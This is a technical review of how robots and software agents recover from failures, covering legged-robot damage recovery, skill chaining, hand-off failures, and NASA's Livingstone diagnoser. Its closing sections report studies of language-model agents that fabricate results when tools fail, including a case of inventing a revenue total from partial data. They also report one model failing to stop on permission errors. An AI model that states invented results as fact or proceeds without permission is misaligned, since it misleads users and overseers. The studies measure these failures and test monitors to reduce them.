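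They also report 57% fewer complete failures (runs unfinished after 80 actions) than with the small archive. The large archive and APROL also failed less often than the small one, but they took more actions. APROL was the slowest, even though only its archives were trained with damage. This is weak evidence against preparing for listed damage, because APROL's original developers used 57 archives and this comparison used 21.

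In a follow-up, *Online Damage Recovery for Physical Robots with Hierarchical Quality-Diversity*, Allard, Smith and colleagues (2022) tested a real robot in a similar maze after removing its right middle leg. All the hierarchical archives came from simulations of an intact robot. Over 16 runs per method, the hierarchy needed a median of 26 actions, 43% fewer than the best baseline, the large flat archive, which needed 46. The small archive needed 53. The follow-up also gives the reduction in simulated failures as 78% instead of 57%.

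The two flat archives did badly for different reasons. With the small archive, the robot could not turn left well after losing a leg on its right side. With the large archive, it coped better with the damage, but planning was so slow that it took more than four times as long to finish as it did with the hierarchy.

Luck in training also mattered. One of the four small archives contained many walks that did not use the missing leg, and with it the robot needed only 28 actions, compared with more than 50 for each of the other three. A builder who tests one archive against one kind of damage could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the method.

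Allard and colleagues also ran part of the experiment proposed earlier, which changes the selector but keeps the library fixed. They replaced the learned choice of leg pattern with a random one. In simulation, the median rose only from 23 actions to 25. On the real robot it rose from 26 to 32, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the random version still beat every flat archive.

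This supports the view that having the right variety matters more than choosing well, but only for the choice of pattern. A random pattern has an even chance of avoiding a single missing leg, and it would probably do worse if fewer patterns worked. Knowing the damage in advance cut the median number of actions from 24 to 19, so better selection would still help. Most importantly, the tree search chose the route throughout, and nobody tested the hierarchy without it.

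Recombining stored movements improved recovery from damage that was absent from training. The evidence comes from one robot body, which had more legs than it needed to walk, and one kind of task, navigating a maze whose wall positions were already available to the robot.

### How many alternatives, and how different

With more alternatives, one is more likely to still work after the damage, but each is harder to perfect. *Evolving Gaits for Damage Control in a Hexapod Robot* (Mailer, Nitschke and Raw, 2021) compared archives with 20,000 and 40,000 cells in 840 simulated recoveries from the failure of one or two legs. It found that the trade-off between the speed of the final gait and the time taken to find it depended on the damage.

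*Automating Damage Recovery in a Legged Robot* (Pouroullis, Blore and colleagues, 2025) tested four sizes, from 5,000 to 40,000 cells, with five types of controller. Three of the five types had their best combined score for speed and diversity at 10,000 cells, one at 5,000 and one at 40,000. The controller that walked fastest after damage also used 10,000 cells.

The best size probably depends on the computing budget. Every archive received 40 million simulated trials, which is 8,000 per cell for the smallest and 1,000 per cell for the largest. With more trials, the larger archives might have matched the smaller ones. In preliminary tests, however, going beyond 40,000 cells made almost no difference to performance.

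A large archive doesn't help if its contents all share a weakness. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-legged robot that learned an archive of 4,096 skills from five hours of real walking. Allard and colleagues calculate that filling Cully's archive on a real robot would have taken 6.3 years. The robot's learning program also learned how to describe the skills, instead of using measurements chosen by a designer.

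This method, URSA, outperformed all the baselines in 5 of 9 simulated damage conditions and 3 of 5 real ones. It did better than the others when an upper leg joint failed in simulation. When a whole leg failed, a rival method with only eight skills, all near-optimal, tended to do better. Grillotti and colleagues attributed URSA's weaker results partly to its use of one neural network for all the skills, which left some skills with similar gaits that relied on the same legs.

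They also warn that the description of a skill affects which alternatives the robot learns. If the description omitted the rear leg joints, for example, the robot would probably learn less varied ways of using its rear legs and would cope worse when one broke. Cully and colleagues got similar results when they picked six measurements at random from a list of 63, which suggests that the description need not be exactly right. Perhaps a robot with six legs and thousands of gaits can tolerate a poor description better than one with four legs.

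The alternatives must also keep working for long enough. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (Kim, 2026) points out that a gait can look good in a short trial and then deteriorate. Kim's method predicts how each of 24 gaits will perform over repeated use and penalizes gaits whose predictions are uncertain. In 108 simulated tasks, it left the robot with a nearly useless gait 27.8 percentage points less often than a method modelled on Intelligent Trial and Error. Penalizing uncertain gaits clearly helped, but the evidence that long-run predictions helped was inconclusive.

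The robot still walked poorly after the worst damage, when a leg had broken or come off. Its average walking quality during recovery was about 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 for a robot that kept its usual gait. The 24 gaits may have been too similar, since all were variations on the intact robot's best gait. A robot with that much damage may also be unable to walk much better.

A legged robot can also recover a gait without a stored library. *Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots* (2025) presents a method that needs no prior training for robots with damaged or missing legs. Preparing a library is therefore worthwhile only if it makes recovery sufficiently faster or safer.

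### Skills taken from repeated behaviour

An agent can also find its skills by looking for patterns in what has already worked. *Accelerating Task Generalisation with Multi-Level Skill Hierarchies* (Cannon and Şimşek, 2024) does this with a method called Fracture Cluster Options (FraCOs). The method cuts successful runs into fragments, each made up of a starting state and the next few actions, and groups similar fragments into clusters.

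Each cluster's score is the average of three quantities: the estimated chance that it appears in a successful run, its share of all the fragments, and how widely its use is spread across runs. The highest-scoring clusters become options. The agent then learns new tasks with these options available, and the process repeats, so later options can contain earlier ones.

In simple grid worlds, agents with more levels of options learned to reach new goals faster, including in unfamiliar layouts, some larger than any they had trained on. Cannon and Şimşek then tested the method on eight arcade-style video games. The agent learned its options on the first 100 levels of each game. On average, it scored higher than three established learning methods on both those levels and later, unseen ones.

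In these experiments, the layout and the goal changed but each action still had the same effect, which would not be true after a robot breaks a leg. In the video games, the agents also kept learning for 5 million steps after receiving their options, whereas a damaged robot may have only a few trials.

The scoring rule would probably work badly for damage recovery because it favours behaviour that is common in successful runs. In a grid of nine rooms, most of the top eight clusters moved the agent through the narrow gaps between rooms, which is useful for almost any goal. A gait that keeps the left middle leg off the ground would score low because it would be rare in an intact robot's successful runs. MAP-Elites would keep that gait if it were the best in its cell. Frequency is therefore a reasonable guide when the agent's surroundings change, but a library for damage recovery also needs behaviours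 that are rarely useful before the damage.

Cannon and Şimşek also had to limit the number of steps in each skill. In the grid worlds, the agent finds a usable option by checking possible sequences of actions and options. With 20 options to arrange, there are 380 sequences of two, 6,840 of three and 116,280 of four. They therefore built each option from only two steps and relied on several levels of options to get longer behaviours. In the video games, where a neural network replaced this check, they used three steps per option.

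### Choosing the grain size

A workable rule is to make each skill as large as possible while ensuring that, if any one part of the robot fails, there is still another way to produce the skill's effect. This requires a list of the robot's parts, which is much shorter than a list of everything that could go wrong with them. Allard and colleagues' archive covered both stuck and missing legs because it contained walks that didn't use the affected legs, so the type of failure didn't matter.

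To apply the rule, the designer can disable one part at a time in a simulator and work out the reach again. If the robot can no longer produce an effect when the gripper fails, the library needs a skill that produces it without the gripper, or smaller skills that the robot can combine to do so. If the robot can still produce every effect, the designer can try joining skills that usually run together, and keep the larger skill if the reach stays the same.

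When skills are too large, the library can't produce some effects. The robot fails repeatedly at a particular effect, as the one with the small archive did at turning left, and giving the selector more time doesn't help. The same thing happens when the library lacks a skill altogether, as with the locked hammer. The designer can tell the two causes apart by checking whether running pieces of existing skills separately would produce the missing effect.

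When skills are too small, a solution exists but the selector takes too long to find it. A typical maze run takes 24 choices with three-second walks. It would take 72 with one-second walks and 432 with single-leg movements. If the robot succeeds when given ten times the planning time, its library probably has the necessary skills, but in pieces that are too small.

Too many alternatives of the right size can also slow the selector, as happened with the large flat archive. Joining skills wouldn't fix that, because those walks already lasted three seconds. Allard and colleagues limited the planner to the 2,981 walks in the top layer and had the leg pattern chosen separately. A designer can therefore use large skills for planning and keep smaller ones underneath for repairs.

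## Making each skill end where the next can start

The reach of the hammer library depends on the assumption that a skill can start whenever the facts it needs are true. But a real robot might pull the drawer out only a few centimetres. *Open* would pass its own test, because the drawer is no longer closed, but the gripper would not fit inside and *pick* would fail. In a hand-off failure like this, a skill passes its own test but ends in a state from which the next skill cannot start. Every skill added to a sequence adds another hand-off that can fail.

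### When a sequence can run

Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018), in *From Skills to Symbols*, give the exact condition under which an agent can be certain of running a whole sequence. Let Z₀ be the set of states the agent might begin in. Let Z₁ be the set of all states it might be in after running the first skill from anywhere in Z₀, let Z₂ be the same after the second skill, and so on. If the skills have starting sets I₁ to Iₙ, the agent can run the sequence with certainty exactly when

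Z₀ ⊆ I₁, Z₁ ⊆ I₂, …, Zₙ₋₁ ⊆ Iₙ,

where ⊆ means "lies entirely inside". An overlap is not enough. If *open* sometimes pulls the drawer out far enough and sometimes doesn't, the agent cannot count on *pick*. Konidaris and colleagues treat the goal as one more skill, which does nothing and can start only in a goal state, so the same test also covers whether the sequence reaches the goal.

Working out each Z is the hard part, because where a skill ends may depend on where it began. It is much easier if each skill always ends in its own small region, wherever it starts. The agent can then compare every skill's end region with every skill's starting set once, which takes 121 comparisons for 11 skills. It draws an arrow from one skill to another if the first skill's end region lies inside the second skill's starting set. The agent can run any sequence of skills that follows the arrows, as long as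 it can start the first one.

Some skills need splitting before this works. "Walk through the door you are facing" can end in several rooms, so the designer would split it into one skill per door. Many other skills change only part of the room, so the agent has to keep track of what earlier skills left behind, and checking neighbouring pairs of skills is no longer enough. For example, a box that the agent puts on the floor during the first skill may not matter until it has to drive past the box during the fifth.

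Certainty is also too much to ask of most robots. In one of Konidaris and colleagues' simulated examples, an agent moves its hand over an object and then uses the object. The distances at which the first skill can end are exactly those at which the second can start. If the agent learns both ranges from experience, a tiny error in either can lead it to conclude that the skills don't connect. Konidaris and colleagues therefore replace the sets with probability distributions and estimate the chance that a plan succeeds. If pₖ is the probability that skill k can start, given that the skills before it have run, then

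P(every skill can start) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

If each hand-off works 95% of the time, a sequence of ten works only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time. To reach 95% overall, each would have to work about 99.5% of the time. A robot with ten faults to clear before *pick* needs ten hand-offs, so it would fail about four times in ten even though the state is within its reach. The loss is much smaller for common failures that need a single fix, because the only hand-off is between that fix and *pick*.

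### Regions that lead to the goal

A designer can also choose the skills so that the condition holds from the outset. *Sequential Composition of Dynamically Dexterous Robot Behaviors* (Burridge, Rizzi and Koditschek, 1999) applies this approach to a robot arm that bats a ping-pong ball with a flat paddle. The ball arrives on one side of a thin beam, and the robot has to bring it to rest on the paddle on the other side. The paddle can pass under the beam, but the robot cannot carry the ball across, so it has to bat the ball over.

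Each skill is a controller that keeps adjusting the paddle to the ball's position and speed. It has a target, such as bouncing the ball at a certain spot, and a region of ball states from which it draws the ball to that target. Burridge and colleagues compare this to sand running down a funnel. One controller *prepares* another if its target lies inside the other's region. The method, called sequential composition, works backwards from the goal:

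1. Give the highest priority to the controller that holds the ball still at the goal.
2. Add the controllers that prepare it, then the controllers that prepare those, and so on.
3. While the robot is running, go down the list and use the first controller whose region contains the ball.

Each controller moves the ball into the region of one with higher priority, so the ball reaches the goal from any state in the union of the regions. The robot has no fixed plan, so if someone knocks the ball sideways, it goes down the list again and uses whichever controller fits the ball's new state, whatever caused the change.

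This is the strongest guarantee available for recovery from disturbances that nobody listed in advance, and the robot can use it without searching. But it holds only inside the union of the controllers' domains, and someone has to put the controllers in order for each new goal.

The list can also have gaps. The controller that holds the ball still cannot take over directly from the one that bounces it, because a bouncing ball has too much energy. Burridge and colleagues filled this gap with a catching controller that takes energy out of the ball. Their final list had 11 controllers, and they ran three sets of 60 trials.

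| Controllers | Throws | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 controllers | careful | 49 (82%) |
| With added "safety nets" | careful | 57 (95%) |
| With safety nets and controllers for fast balls | wild | 23 (38%) |

In theory the 11 controllers should never have lost a carefully thrown ball, but the real ball did not move quite as the model predicted. It went outside all of the regions five times while crossing the beam and six times between being caught and coming to rest.

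The safety nets were low-priority controllers that covered larger regions but that Burridge and colleagues had not shown to be safe. The researchers also made the catching region smaller, so the robot gave up on a bad catch sooner. Failed catches became more common, but the robot recovered from 52 of 55, compared with 6 of 12 before. Adding controllers without a safety guarantee therefore made the whole system more reliable.

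Most of the wild throws failed because the ball landed too far away for the arm to reach it in time. The regions described the ball's state but not the arm's position. When the ball was thrown well and landed near the paddle, the robot succeeded 23 times out of 25. The guarantee covers only the variables the designer included, just as the hammer library's reach did not account for a lock that nobody had thought of.

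Burridge and colleagues worked out their regions by hand, from simulations and tests on the robot. *Skill Discovery in Continuous Reinforcement Learning Domains using Skill Chaining* (Konidaris and Barto, 2009) showed how an agent can learn them. The agent first learns a skill that reaches the goal from nearby. It records where its attempts succeed and fail, and trains a classifier to estimate the skill's starting set. That set becomes the target for a new skill, whose starting set becomes the next target, until the chain reaches back to where the agent begins. If the agent reaches a target by several routes, the chain branches into a tree.

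Skill chaining was tested in a simulated game where the agent steers a ball around obstacles and into a hole. Over 100 runs, agents that built chains did significantly better after 50 attempts than agents without skills, and their solutions were more consistent. The method needs no model of the ball's motion, but it offers no formal guarantee because the agent only estimates each skill's starting set. The tree of skills also grows only where the agent has been, so if a failure takes the agent somewhere new, it is outside every starting set until it has practised there.

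### The same skills alone and in chains

Nobody can calculate such regions for many current robots, because their skills are neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (Rui, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such skills work alone and in chains on BEHAVIOR-1K, a set of simulated household tasks.

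Tests of a single skill began from a moment loaded from a human demonstration, just before that skill was about to start. In the chained runs, each skill began wherever the previous one had left the robot and the objects. A software agent chose the skills, checked the camera images with a vision-language model, and retried or changed the plan when a check failed.

| Skill | Successes when tested alone |
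|---|---|
| Place on a surface | 6 of 6 (100%) |
| Open a door | 7 of 7 (100%) |
| Pick up an object | 28 of 29 (97%) |
| Turn on a switch | 7 of 8 (88%) |
| Place in a container | 11 of 13 (85%) |
| Move to an object | 27 of 35 (77%) |
| Close a door | 4 of 6 (67%) |

In thirty chained runs, three for each of ten tasks, the robot completed an average of 19.5% of the steps in the reference plan. It completed half the plan for turning on a radio and none of the plan for hiding Easter eggs.

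Some of this loss would occur even with perfect hand-offs, because the skills sometimes fail on their own. Tested separately, they succeeded in 90 of 104 trials, or 87%. A robot that ran a 12-step plan at that rate and stopped at its first failure would complete about 44% of the steps on average. The robot in the experiment did worse, even though it could retry.

The comparison is rough because the success criteria differed. When the skills ran alone, the vision-language model judged them and people reviewed its decisions. For the chained runs, one person watched the videos and gave credit only for steps in the reference plan, even if another plan would have worked. Several skills also had fewer than ten tests. The size of the gap is uncertain, though chaining seems likely to lower success somewhat.

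Rui and colleagues sorted 130 failed attempts from one round of ten runs by cause:

- In 58, the robot reached the object but lost its grip, failed to work a switch or handle, or put the object in the wrong place.
- In 37, the target was out of view or the robot went to the wrong object.
- In 35, the robot stopped too far away for the next skill to begin.

They attribute all three kinds to chaining, because the same skills worked from clean starts. This explanation is clearest for the 35 cases in which the robot stopped too far away. The robot could lose its grip because it started from an awkward position, but some grasps fail from a good position too. The causes also come from the vision-language model's explanations. Two people checked a sample of 21 of its decisions that a skill had failed and confirmed 20, but they did not check the causes.

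A stricter test at the end of a skill can prevent some bad hand-offs. Rui and colleagues first accepted a move if the robot had reached the right area, but later changed the test to require the target to be within arm's reach. With the stricter test, the robot attempted 99 moves instead of 74 and finished one of the ten tasks instead of none, though one extra success is weak evidence. They also propose, but have not tested, making the test depend on the next skill, so that a robot about to open a door must have the handle within reach.

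### Changes that should make no difference

A skill can fail even when everything it needs is in place, because an earlier skill has changed something that is irrelevant to it but visible in its camera images. *BOSS* (2025), by Yang, Zhao and colleagues, calls this *observation-space shift*. In one example, a robot puts a potato in a bowl and then has to move the bowl to a cabinet. The robot can lift the bowl just as well with a potato in it, but the skill can still fail because all its training images showed an empty bowl.

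A planner that reasons with predicates will miss the problem, because every listed condition for moving the bowl is true. The skill's real starting set is smaller than the set of states that meet those conditions. This also undermines the assumption behind the 2ⁿ figure that each fix works regardless of which other faults are present. If the demonstrations of *push* all showed a closed drawer, the skill may fail when the drawer is open, even if the drawer is far from the block.

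Yang and colleagues tested four learning methods on 44 simulated tasks, with one irrelevant change to each scene. Depending on the method, performance fell on 50% to 68% of the tasks. On those tasks, the success rate dropped by an average of 34% to 67% of its original value. The average drop across all 44 tasks was smaller, because performance on the other tasks stayed the same or improved. Making two or three changes lowered performance more than making one.

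More varied training data did not reliably help in tests by Yang and colleagues, who altered the scenes automatically and replayed the demonstrations in them to expand the training set from 2,000 demonstrations to 57,000. Training on the larger set helped one method slightly, made no difference to another and made the other two worse. They suggest that some of the methods could not cope with so much visual variety, and that there are too many possible combinations of changes to cover with data alone.

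In *Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams*, Wagh, Fang and colleagues (2026) investigated which changes do the most damage. They focused on ten three-skill chains from the same benchmark that the robot completed at most 30% of the time. The skills in these chains worked 79% of the time from their normal starting states. When the robot ran them in sequence, 88.5% of runs completed the first skill, 34.3% completed two and only 7.6% completed all three.

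When the robot stalled, Wagh and colleagues used the simulator to put parts of the scene back to normal.

| What they put back | Runs that completed all three skills |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.8% |
| The arm | 13.2% |
| The arm and the drawers | 21.2% |
| The arm and the other objects that earlier skills had moved | 26.8% |
| Everything | 51.8% |

The 9.8% comes from a smaller set of runs than the 7.6%. Open drawers and displaced objects caused most of the damage. Closing the drawers and putting the objects back helped more than the two separate gains combined, probably because either problem alone can stop the next skill.

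Wagh and colleagues ran a skill eight times from the states in which the robot had stalled, and it failed every time. A search over simple arm movements, which used the simulator to predict each result, also failed. The robot had no skill for restoring the scene, so a better selector of existing skills could not have helped.

### Repairing the hand-off

A designer can change the later skill, the earlier skill or the scene between them.

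In *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation*, Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz (2026) trained each later skill from the states in which the earlier one actually ended. Their simulated arm had to reach for a cube, grasp it and lift it. Once the reaching skill was good enough, they ran it 500 times, saved the complete state of the simulator after each success, and started the grasping skill's training from those states. They did the same between grasping and lifting.

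In 450 test runs, the three skills succeeded 95.6%, 91.2% and 98.5% of the time, counting only runs in which the earlier skills had worked. Multiplying these rates gives a success rate of about 86% for the whole chain. Each skill's rate was within three percentage points of its rate when tested separately, so the hand-offs caused few extra failures. But Nouri and colleagues did not train a version from ordinary starting states, so the experiment does not show how much the method helped.

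This remedy suits sequences the designer knows in advance. Recovery may require running the skills in almost any order, and 11 skills form 110 ordered pairs of different skills. Training on every pair might be feasible, but changes also build up over longer sequences.

*SkillWeave* (Tamura, Dong and colleagues, 2026) steers the earlier skill and leaves the later one unchanged. Near the end of a skill, the robot samples several possible next movements from that skill's policy, predicts where each would leave its arm and hand, and picks the one that ends closest to the positions in which demonstrations of the next skill began. It repeats this until it is close enough or runs out of time.

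A real robot hand attempted three tasks: turning a cube, unscrewing a nut and putting it away, and preparing a kettle. It completed 3 of 60 runs without steering and 16 with it. If every hand-off were perfect, multiplying the skills' separate success rates would give an expected average of 30%, so most of the remaining failures probably came from the skills themselves.

The method compares only the positions of the arm and hand and ignores the rest of the scene, so steering would not have closed an open drawer. It worked well for Tamura and colleagues, whose robot went straight from one skill to the next, sometimes with an object in its fingers. Putting the arm back made little difference in Wagh and colleagues' experiment, but their simulator already returned the arm to a standard position between skills.

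Wagh and colleagues trained a *restoration skill* that returns the drawer to its usual position when a monitor detects that the robot has stalled. The arm then goes back to its standard pose, and the robot retries the interrupted skill. They also gave the later skills extra training on the imperfect states that restoration leaves behind. Together these measures raised the success rate from 7.6% to 26.5%. Restoration alone reached 17.5% and the extra training alone 11.4%, but neither improvement was statistically significant. A robot that only returned its arm to the standard pose and retried reached 12.9%.

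| Remedy | Test | Without it | With it | With ideal hand-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train the later skill on real end states | simulated arm, 3 skills | not tested | 86% | 91% |
| Steer the earlier skill | real robot, 2 or 3 skills | 5% | 27% | 30% |
| Restore the scene, with extra training | simulated arm, 3 skills, ten hard chains | 7.6% | 26.5% | 51.8% |

For the training and steering experiments, the last column is the product of the skills' separate success rates. For restoration, it is the result when the simulator put everything back exactly. The tasks differed too much to rank the remedies by success rate, but restoration left the largest gap.

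Restoration can also do harm. When the next skill had to operate the drawer being restored, restoration could undo that skill's work, and in one such chain success fell from 32% to 21%. In chains where an open drawer got in the way of an unrelated skill, restoration raised success from almost nothing to about 28%. Three chains never succeeded, because a loose object was in the way and the restoration skill could move only drawers. Wagh and colleagues trained another skill for loose objects. It worked 65% of the time on its own, but the full chain still succeeded only about 10% of the time.

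Restoration also cannot help when the unfamiliar part of the scene is the result the robot wanted. If the robot has put a potato in a bowl, returning the bowl to its familiar state would mean taking the potato out again, so the later skill has to work with the potato in the bowl.

A builder can choose a remedy by running the later skill from a clean start and from the earlier skill's real end states. If it fails from both, the skill itself is weak. If it fails only from the real end states, the builder can reset the robot's pose and parts of the scene separately, as Wagh and colleagues did, to see which causes the failure.

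### Why failures make hand-offs harder

In an ordinary task, each skill begins from a state that an earlier success produced, and the designer can collect those states and train on them. A failure leaves the robot in a state the designer did not plan for. Demonstrations of successful work contain few such states, so even if a skill works well in the normal sequence, the robot may be outside that skill's starting set when it needs the skill to recover.

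A recovery needs at least two hand-offs, one from the failed state into a recovery skill and one from the end of the recovery back into the task. The designer can prepare the return to the task by running the recovery skill, which is already in the library, and collecting its end states, but can't collect in advance the states that an unanticipated failure will produce. Suppose that the first recovery skill can start from only half of those failed states, and that three later hand-offs each work 95% of the time. All the hand-offs then succeed in 0.5 × 0.95³ ≈ 43% of recoveries. Making the three later hand-offs perfect would raise this only to 50%.

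It therefore makes sense to put most of the effort into the skills a robot will use first after a failure. These skills need large starting sets and should end in states from which many other skills can start. Burridge and colleagues' safety nets had this role, and they worked without any information about why the ball had gone astray. Wagh and colleagues trained their restoration skills on about 14,000 states saved from stalled runs. These states vary far more than those in clean demonstrations, although they all came from three simulated kitchens.

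If only the robot's own body is out of position, the first skill may just need to back away and return to a standard pose. Objects are harder to reposition, because each kind of obstruction may need a different movement. Backing away from the box would return the arm to a familiar position, but the pencil would still be lying across the rim.

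## Detecting a failure and working out what caused it

A robot with a skill for removing pencils still can't close the box if it doesn't notice that the lid is ajar, or if it blames its own aim and pushes the lid again. To choose a recovery, an agent may have to judge three things:

- whether something has gone wrong;
- what state the world is now in;
- which cause to act on.

An agent can detect a failure, and even identify its cause, without knowing its effects. Suppose a payment request times out. The agent can tell that something went wrong, but not whether the payment went through. If it assumes that the payment failed and tries again, the customer may pay twice. Even if the agent learned that a network fault had caused the timeout, it would still have to check the account.

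An agent can sometimes recover without knowing what caused a failure. Cully and colleagues' six-legged robot recovered by measuring the speed of each gait it tried, without working out which leg had broken. This worked because testing a bad gait took only a few seconds. Knowing the cause matters more when different causes need different remedies and a wrong guess has serious consequences.

### Building a diagnosis from component models

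*A Model-based Approach to Reactive Self-Configuring Systems* (Williams and Nayak, 1996) describes Livingstone, a NASA program that diagnoses failures by combining models of single components. This avoids storing a list of failures and their symptoms, which would soon grow too long because failures can occur in combination. Engineers describe each type of component once, listing its normal and failed modes and how it behaves in each. They also specify how the components connect. For example, the driver that controls a valve can be on, off, resettable or failed, and it passes commands to the valve when it is on but not when it is off.

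A diagnosis gives every component a mode. Livingstone finds one, and a repair, as follows:

1. It goes through the possible diagnoses, starting with the likeliest, and looks for those that fit the sensor readings.
2. When a diagnosis contradicts the readings, it identifies a set of modes that is enough to cause the contradiction, and skips every other diagnosis that contains the same set.
3. It then searches for the cheapest commands that would move the spacecraft from the diagnosed state to one that meets its current goals.

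Suppose a camera's switch has one sensor for its position and another for the current, and each of these three parts fails independently with a probability of 1 in 1,000. After a command to turn the camera off, the current sensor still shows a current. If the position sensor reads "on", a stuck switch explains both readings, whereas if the switch worked, both sensors would have to fail, which has a probability of one in a million. If the position sensor reads "off", the current sensor is probably wrong, because otherwise the switch and the position sensor must both have failed. Both diagnoses come from comparing probabilities, so nobody has to write a rule for either pattern of readings.

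Williams and Nayak tested Livingstone on a simulated spacecraft with 80 components averaging 3.5 modes each, which allows up to 3.5⁸⁰ (about 3 × 10⁴³) diagnoses. In seven failure scenarios, Livingstone examined no more than 16 diagnoses and 20 sets of commands, and each search took a few seconds on a 1990s workstation. Livingstone usually ended with more than one diagnosis, because spacecraft carry too few sensors to tell every failure apart.

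In *Remote Agent Experiment*, Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000) explain that Livingstone's models include only distinctions that would change the response. For example, a switch may be stuck because its driver failed or because too much current welded it shut. If both faults look the same and need the same recovery, one mode can represent both. Most types of component also have an "unknown" mode that fits any behaviour, so Livingstone can conclude that a component has failed when no other mode fits the readings, even if nobody foresaw how it would fail. The spacecraft can then try to work around the component, but the "unknown" mode doesn't indicate how to repair it.

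### Deep Space 1

Livingstone flew on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe in May 1999 as part of Remote Agent, which also included a planner and an executive to carry out the plans. When a step failed, the executive requested a repair from Livingstone. If no repair worked, the planner made a new plan. Generating a plan took 50 to 90 minutes.

The flight model included 12 switches, each with seven modes: on, off, popped on, popped off, stuck on, stuck off and unknown. A single description of a switch therefore covered 7¹², or about 14 billion, combinations of modes.

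The team simulated four faults by feeding the software false readings. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) reports that the software handled all four.

| Simulated fault | Response |
|---|---|
| Camera switch stuck on | Made a new plan that left the camera on |
| Electronics unit not responding | Reactivated the unit |
| Faulty sensor | Blamed the sensor, not the device it measured |
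| Thruster valve stuck closed | Switched to a different set of thrusters |

In the thruster test, the spacecraft's pointing error showed that one of two valves was stuck but not which one. Livingstone didn't need to identify the stuck valve because switching thrusters worked in either case.

The flight model already had failed modes for the switches, units, sensors and valves involved, so these tests don't show how Livingstone would handle a failure that nobody had listed. Williams and Nayak report that it handled unanticipated simulator bugs in an earlier simulated mission, which is closer to a test of unlisted failures, but they give no details. *Artificial Intelligence May Aid Space Mission Technical Glitches* reports that NASA later tried a more powerful version on its Earth Observing-1 satellite, again with simulated faults.

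Deep Space 1 also had two real failures during the experiment, both in software that the component models did not cover. On the morning of 18 May, the team realised that Remote Agent had not turned off the ion engine on schedule. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) traces this to a timing error in the executive, which had left two of its processes each waiting for a signal from the other. The spacecraft itself was healthy and Livingstone had no model of the executive, so it had no failed component to diagnose.

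JPL quotes a team member as saying that Remote Agent supplied a list of possible reasons for the bug. The team's technical reports instead describe engineers tracing the bug with telemetry and low-level commands. The engineers found the cause that afternoon and completed the remaining 30% of the experiment's objectives in a six-hour run on 21 May.

The bug had never appeared in about 3,000 runs on the ground. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues had found an error of the same form in another part of the executive in 1997, as they report in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. They used a model checker, a program that tries every order in which parallel processes can take their steps. In both cases, a process checked whether anything had changed and, if not, went to sleep until the next change. If a change came after the check but before the process fell asleep, the process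 missed it.

The other failure came during the run on 21 May, when a message about the ion engine never reached Remote Agent. Its estimate of the engine's state was wrong from then on, though this turned out to be harmless. A monitor that reports only changes can leave a mistaken estimate in place until the next change. Bernard and colleagues note that resending the readings at regular intervals could have prevented the problem.

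### When a tool fails without an error message

Agents built on language models usually have no component models. They read whatever a tool returns and decide whether to trust it. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested four such agents on 30 tasks involving files, databases, a local web server and a command line. They made one tool fail in each run and designed every task so that it could still be solved another way.

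Over 2,100 runs, the agents gave the right answer 45.6% of the time. In 37.1% of runs they admitted failure or gave no result, and in the other 17.3% they stated a wrong or unsupported result as fact. The rates depended on the fault:

| Fault | Invented result | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or altered data, no error message | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
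| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

In one example, an agent received only half of the rows it had asked for and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. The 38.3% figure probably understates the danger of incomplete data, because this fault left the tool's output unchanged in 84 of the 307 runs in which it fired.

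Kaynar and colleagues also kept the point of failure fixed and changed only what the tool returned. Agents invented results in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data and in 16.0% when it returned an explicit refusal. For the weakest model, Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were close, at 37% and 33%.

Models that were good at recovering did not always admit when they had failed. DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 found the right answer about equally often, 67.6% and 62.9% of the time, but Haiku invented results in 19.0% of runs and DeepSeek in 5.5%. When data was incomplete or altered, even DeepSeek invented results in 27.2% of runs.

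When the researchers removed the step in which the agents reason before acting, the agents invented results in 25.6% of runs instead of 17.3%. Telling the agents never to make up a value lowered the rate to 13.7%, but it didn't help when data was incomplete, presumably because the agents didn't detect that anything was missing.

The researchers then added a monitor. After an error appeared, a stronger language model watched each step and could send the agent advice. Before the agent submitted its answer, ordinary code checked whether the main figures appeared in any tool's output, and recalculated sums and averages. If a check failed, the agent had one chance to revise its answer.

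| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, all faults | 45.6% | 56.3% |
| Invented result, all faults | 17.3% | 10.8% |
| Invented result, incomplete or altered data | 38.3% | 32.1% |

Checking answers against tool outputs worked better than asking a language model whether they looked invented. An early version of the monitor used the language model and rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones. However, some of the final version's gain may have come from the stronger model's advice rather than from the new check.

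The monitor did little about incomplete data because it normally acted only after an error message. It took no action in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault. The check on the final answer couldn't help much either, since a total calculated from half the rows is consistent with the rows the agent received.

### How the error reaches the agent

An error message helps only if the agent acts on it, and that can depend on where the message appears. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested 13 open models on three kinds of error. The right response was to repeat the call if the fault was temporary, correct the call if the message named the mistake, and stop and tell the user if the agent lacked permission.

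Normally, the error stays in the conversation as the tool's result. In that setup, when the fault was temporary, five of the first six models retried the call in at most 37% of cases. Woo and colleagues instead removed the failed call and described it in a note added to the user's message. With this change, the same five models nearly always responded correctly to temporary and correctable faults.

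With permission errors, though, this change could do serious damage. Here is how often Llama-3.3-70B stopped when it should have:

| How the error reached the model | Stopped correctly |
|---|---|
| As the tool's result | 95% |
| Failed call removed, note with advice in the user's message | 2% |
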